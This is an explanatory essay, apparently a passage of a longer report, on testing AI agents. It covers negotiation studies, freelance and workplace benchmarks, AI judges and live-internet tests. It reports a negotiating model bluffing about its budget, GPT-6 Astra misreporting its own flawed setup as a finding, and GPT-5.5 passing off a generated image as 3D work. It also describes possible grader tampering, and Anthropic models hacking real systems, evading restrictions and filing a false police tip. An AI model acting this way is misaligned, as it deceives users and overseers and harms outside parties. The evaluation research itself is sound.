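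A buyer with a $10,000 budget who pays $8,400 to a seller whose cost is $8,000 earns a reward of 0.8. If the two don't reach a deal, the buyer earns 0. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, any deal earns a negative reward, and offering more than the budget earns −1.

The model first learned to open with very low offers, but sellers refused to deal and progress stalled. It then learned to open a little higher, and finally it lowered its opening offers again while using conversation to keep the seller engaged. On products it hadn't seen, its average reward rose from 0.01 to 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, an opponent it had never faced, it earned 0.41, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer earned 0.18. It reached a deal in only 75% of those negotiations, against 91% for GPT-5.4, so ranking the agents by deal rate would again have favored the one that earned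 less.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of training with a negotiation over a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The model was the buyer and had a budget of $56, while the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the model opened at $50, then offered $56 and called it "my max budget". It paid $56 and won none of the surplus. After training, it opened at $10, rose to $25 and then offered $30, saying "I can go no higher". The seller accepted, and the model won 79% of the surplus.

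The buyer could have gone $26 higher. Many people accept that kind of bluff in haggling, and this is only one example; the study didn't measure lying. The trained buyer also said it was tight on budget, which closely matches a sample line in its instructions, so training may not have taught it to say that. But the reward depends only on the price, the limits and the rules of the game, so if false claims get better prices, training will reinforce them.

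Bergemann and colleagues got a different result when they trained two smaller models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate a stronger model's negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in most cases but made them walk away more often. As a seller to GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 49.3% of possible deals after imitation, down from 97.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised its closing rate to 99.0%, but its share of the surplus fell back to its starting level of about 40%. Reinforcement learning also led the smaller model to accept more bad deals. When it was selling to o3-mini and no worthwhile deal existed, it took a loss 6.5% of the time, up from 0.25% after imitation.

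Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward: closing a deal could earn something and walking away earned nothing, so the models learned to close. A deal at a loss also earned nothing, so the reward didn't teach them to refuse one. This explains the bad deals well, but it can't fully explain why the models stopped holding out. Walking away also earned nothing in the study by Liu and colleagues, yet their model learned to bargain harder. The two studies differed in model size, opponents and KL penalty, and neither isolated the effect of any of these.

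### Real markets and whether users notice

Companies already use negotiating agents. Walmart uses software from Pactum to negotiate smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu. They also describe Project Deal, in which Anthropic's employees had Claude agents trade their real belongings without human involvement in the bargaining. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. Liang and Xu found a similar pattern within OpenAI's models, where a weaker buyer got slightly worse terms from the same seller. Project Deal doesn't settle whether the pattern holds between different companies' models, where the more capable model was not always the stronger bargainer.

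People also influence their agents by how they instruct them. Liang and Xu cite a competition in which 286 participants' agents held 182,812 negotiations. Prompting strategy was a central influence on the results. In another study they cite, everyone used the same model, but results still varied considerably depending on who wrote the instructions. If skill at instructing an agent matters this much, people who bargain badly may not catch up just by getting the same agent as everyone else.

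An owner whose agent sells at $8,100 sees only a quick sale for more than the dealer offered. PieArena's students negotiated against agents rather than having agents negotiate for them, and none of the other experiments described here asked people to judge the deals their own agents made. These experiments therefore don't measure how often users notice a bad deal, but many probably would not.

A company with thousands of contracts can randomly assign two agents to similar suppliers and compare the average prices they negotiate. Someone selling one car can't do that, but they can read the agent's messages with the buyer. They won't learn the most the buyer would have paid, but they may see that the agent accepted the first offer or told the buyer the lowest price they would take.

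## Testing AI on real work

A program can score a negotiation because researchers set both sides' limits in advance, but nobody can set comparable limits for a bathroom redesign or a research report. To test an agent on that kind of work, someone has to give it a realistic job and judge whether the result is good enough.

### What a test has to settle

A car dealer who wants to know whether an agent could write advertisements for every car on the lot first has to choose cars for a test. Ten hatchbacks with full service histories would be an easy test and reveal little about how the agent would handle an old van with a replacement engine. The dealer also has to decide how much to tell the agent, since a new salesperson would see past advertisements and could ask colleagues. Someone then has to judge the results, and the dealer's best salesperson may be stricter than buyers. When a new AI model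 comes out, the dealer needs to repeat the test with equally difficult cars and equally strict judges, because otherwise a higher score may only mean that the test got easier.

Researchers call a test valid if its score supports the conclusions people draw from it. Realistic tests are usually more valid, but they cost more money and are harder to control. The dealer could publish the agent's advertisements and count the sales, but sales also depend on the season, and a false claim could cost a real buyer money. Scoring advertisements for invented cars against a checklist would be cheap and easy to repeat, but it wouldn't show whether an advertisement would make anyone want the car.

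Human judges can also be inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on exams run by chatbots, reviews research on marking that goes back to 1912. In one study of computing education, 28 graders used the same rubric, but their agreement was close to zero. They were also inconsistent when they marked the same work twice. In a British medical exam, the examiner's strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. A careful test therefore needs several judges for each piece of work, which multiplies its cost.

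### Real freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test from jobs that people had already paid for. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, bought most of the projects from freelancers on the freelancing website Upwork. Each project includes a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The 240 projects include animations, floor plans, games and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the full set represents more than 6,000 hours of work. Buying existing work kept the average payment to freelancers down to $41 per sample.

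An agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three trained judges compare it with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority verdict counts, and the main score is

automation rate = projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's / all projects

The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that a design could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards. They had judges assess the work as a whole instead.

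In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. The worst of the six agents completed two. With so few successes, one lucky success could change the ranking, so judges also compared the agents' work against one another's. That comparison can detect progress on projects that no agent has completed to a professional standard.

Scores have since risen fast. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report from July, gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, from a test that American export controls had interrupted after 218 projects. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude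 Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the rise in scores up to the middle of 2026 came from a better harness, the setup in which a model works. By then the Center for AI Safety was giving agents a desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It had also added a critic that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. The center says this improved results but doesn't say by how much. The higher scores are real, since people who use agents can use a good harness too, but they measure the model and harness together.

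Each new result takes a lot of time and money. In the original study, a judge took 11.4 minutes on average to compare an agent's work with the professional's, so three judges would need about 137 hours in total to assess all 240 projects. The centre also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, or up to $36,000 for the whole set.

The judges in the original study agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. If they each accepted 41% at random, they would agree only 52% of the time, so a high rate of agreement on Fable 5.2's work would be much better evidence that judges share a standard. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex.

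The centre found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took professionals longer. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still struggle to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will succeed at short jobs and fail at long ones.

The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, as well as work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The professional who did each job supplied the brief and files, and the researchers checked that these were sufficient. An agent can therefore score well without having to discover preferences the client didn't state.

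### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has proposed a simpler test, which is to keep checking how well AI does tasks that people regularly do at work. In February 2026, one of its researchers tested AI agents on tasks from his own job, and the agents failed all of them.

The group then expanded the test to 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would, with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Its work was judged by the criteria the group applies to its own staff.

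In the October round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output at so short a length that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models, and someone who read only the report might have believed it.

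A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the group's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Fable 5.2 matched a professional on 41.3% of freelance projects but never met Epoch AI's standard. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent with a 41.3% chance of success on each of 11 independent tasks would fail all of them only about 0.3% of the time.

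The freelance projects come with everything needed to do them, and the work only has to satisfy a reasonable client. Epoch AI's tasks require a model to gather context, learn a house style from examples and decide which findings matter, and the people judging the result know exactly what they want. A shop owner who needs a logo would learn more from the freelance projects, while a research group that will publish an agent's work under its own name would learn more from a test like Epoch AI's.

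Epoch AI also drops tasks that models can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. A model that scores zero on the remaining tasks may therefore still be able to do some of the group's work.

An agent's score also depends on how the test combines results for individual criteria. If a job has 20 criteria and an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it will meet 90% of the criteria on average but all 20 on only 12% of jobs. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects with thousands of scattered emails, messages and data files, shows a similar gap. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model, but all of them on just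 3% of tasks.

### Choosing which jobs to test

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Experts then compared a model's result with a professional's without knowing which was which, so prejudice for or against AI couldn't affect their judgments unless the style of the work revealed who had produced it.

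In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best models were approaching experts in quality on GDPval's tasks. That same month, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of work. Mazeika and colleagues, who created the Remote Labor Index, describe GDPval's tasks as kinds that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. The index's projects include much more design, audio and video, and require an agent to complete a whole commission.

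GDPval is unusually broad, yet most occupations still have little or no coverage in any test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examined 29 benchmarks and found that only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five test questions. These included 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells benchmarks and training data, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps, but the difference between those two fields is large.

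In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of the economy. Many jobs can't justify the price of the best models, they say, so a test of those models should concentrate on the fields where they will matter most. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. That makes sense for following the most advanced models, but an estate agent would learn very little from the resulting score.

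### Work that passes a check but fails a review

Human judging is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opens both the agent's work and the professional's in the appropriate programs, then decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The center adjusted the judge's threshold until its verdicts matched those of humans on four earlier models, then tested it on two new models.

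| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People rejected at least about 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the AI judge passed, and 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects, even assuming the judge passed every project people accepted. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.90. Such a judge can help a developer see which of two versions is better, but a company using it to decide whether to replace a designer would badly overestimate how often the AI's work is acceptable.

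One of GPT-5.5's projects helps explain the errors. A client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator to make it, and the 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge could only discover this by opening the model and inspecting its shape, and today's agents are still weak at operating 3D modeling software. This problem is separate from AI graders' biases towards long or flattering text, because here the judge would have to do part of a designer's job.

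A correct answer can also fall short because of what it leaves out. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work with 50 sets of messy records, a client called Anna asks whether selling her flat in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but didn't mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. An automatic check of the answer to her question would pass it, but a good accountant would have warned her, since property sales often take longer than planned.

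### Getting it right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on a single try. Someone who relies on an agent every day also needs to know how often it succeeds repeatedly. If each try has an independent chance p of success, then

chance of k successes in a row = pᵏ

An agent that answers 90% of buyers' emails correctly has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting eight in a row right. To get eight in a row right 90% of the time, it would need to answer 98.7% of emails correctly.

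Some benchmarks instead count a task as solved if at least one of several tries succeeds. With four tries, the same agent would score 99.99%. This measure is reasonable if a test suite can pick out the good attempt, but misleading for an agent that sends emails, because a buyer will read the bad email.

The formula also assumes that failures are random. If an agent always handles nine types of email correctly and always fails on the tenth, it will succeed 90% of the time, but repeating any one email eight times will give eight successes or eight failures. Its owner could learn to answer the tenth type personally, but would have to check every email if failures were random. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by running the same task several times.

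*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The Google team had 18 models try each question repeatedly.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on every try and every variant. If errors were random, a model with a 97% success rate would answer four questions correctly on all four tries, or 16 times in a row, only 61% of the time. The leading models' errors therefore seem to cluster on certain questions. Many of these involve pictures, since mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason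 helped much less with pictures than with text.

These rates don't describe easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for weak spots. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also tested single answers without tools. An agent has many more chances to make mistakes during a long task, but it may also notice and correct them.

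### Users played by language models

When a test includes a conversation, researchers often have a language model play the user, as in the tests of how agents handle missing information. Hiring people for thousands of conversations is expensive, and each person would respond a little differently. A simulated user lets researchers test every agent with the same user and repeat the test whenever a new model appears.

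A simulated car owner whose instructions set a minimum price of $5,000 will give that figure whenever the agent asks. A real owner might say "around five, I suppose", take a day to reply, and then refuse $5,100 because the buyer was rude. Simulated users also usually start with settled preferences, so they are a poor test of whether an agent can help someone who is still deciding.

In the website study by Zhou, Xi and colleagues, human judges found a much smaller improvement than an AI grader did, but the users were still simulated. To check the simulated users as well, researchers could have real people take their place in a sample of the same tasks and see whether the agents rank in the same order.

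### Leaked answers and false scores

A model may have read a test's questions and answers during training, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private and made sure that none of the project descriptions can be found through a web search. For professional work that is online, they block agents from visiting the relevant websites. Kelly and colleagues publish only about a fifth of their questions. Secrecy makes leaks less likely, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair.

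Testing a model on new material is another way to check whether it is just repeating what it has read. Epoch AI tested models on the video game Slay the Spire, which came out nearly ten years ago and has plenty of written advice for a model to learn from, and then on its sequel, released in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that at the hardest level, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the old game and 35% in the new one. The new game's hardest level is easier, and the best human players also win more often there, at about 95% compared with 85%. The result doesn't show how much the old advice helped, but it suggests that the model was not just repeating it.

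An agent may also raise its score by interfering with the test. It can change its marks if it can open the file that stores them, or produce whatever the grading program accepts if it can read that program. Researchers can prevent both by keeping the marks and the grader on a separate system the agent can't access. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge the finished work on their own platform. This protects the marks but doesn't stop an agent from submitting something misleading, as GPT-5.5 did with the bathroom.

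### When a test reaches real systems

The most realistic place to test an AI agent is the live internet, where websites change, forms fail and other people respond. But the agent's mistakes there can affect people who never agreed to take part in the test.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to be isolated, but according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

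Anthropic later judged that the models' actions were misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept working on the exercises they had been given, didn't try to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. The company thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything. But Claude Mythos 5 had mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, and when Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model recognised a greater possibility of harm and still took offensive actions.

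In October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little of anyone's time, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

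Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its researchers can still test agents on copies of websites, where a false report reaches nobody and every agent sees the same pages. But someone has to build those copies and keep them up to date, and an agent that behaves well on them may still encounter something on the real site that is missing from the copy.
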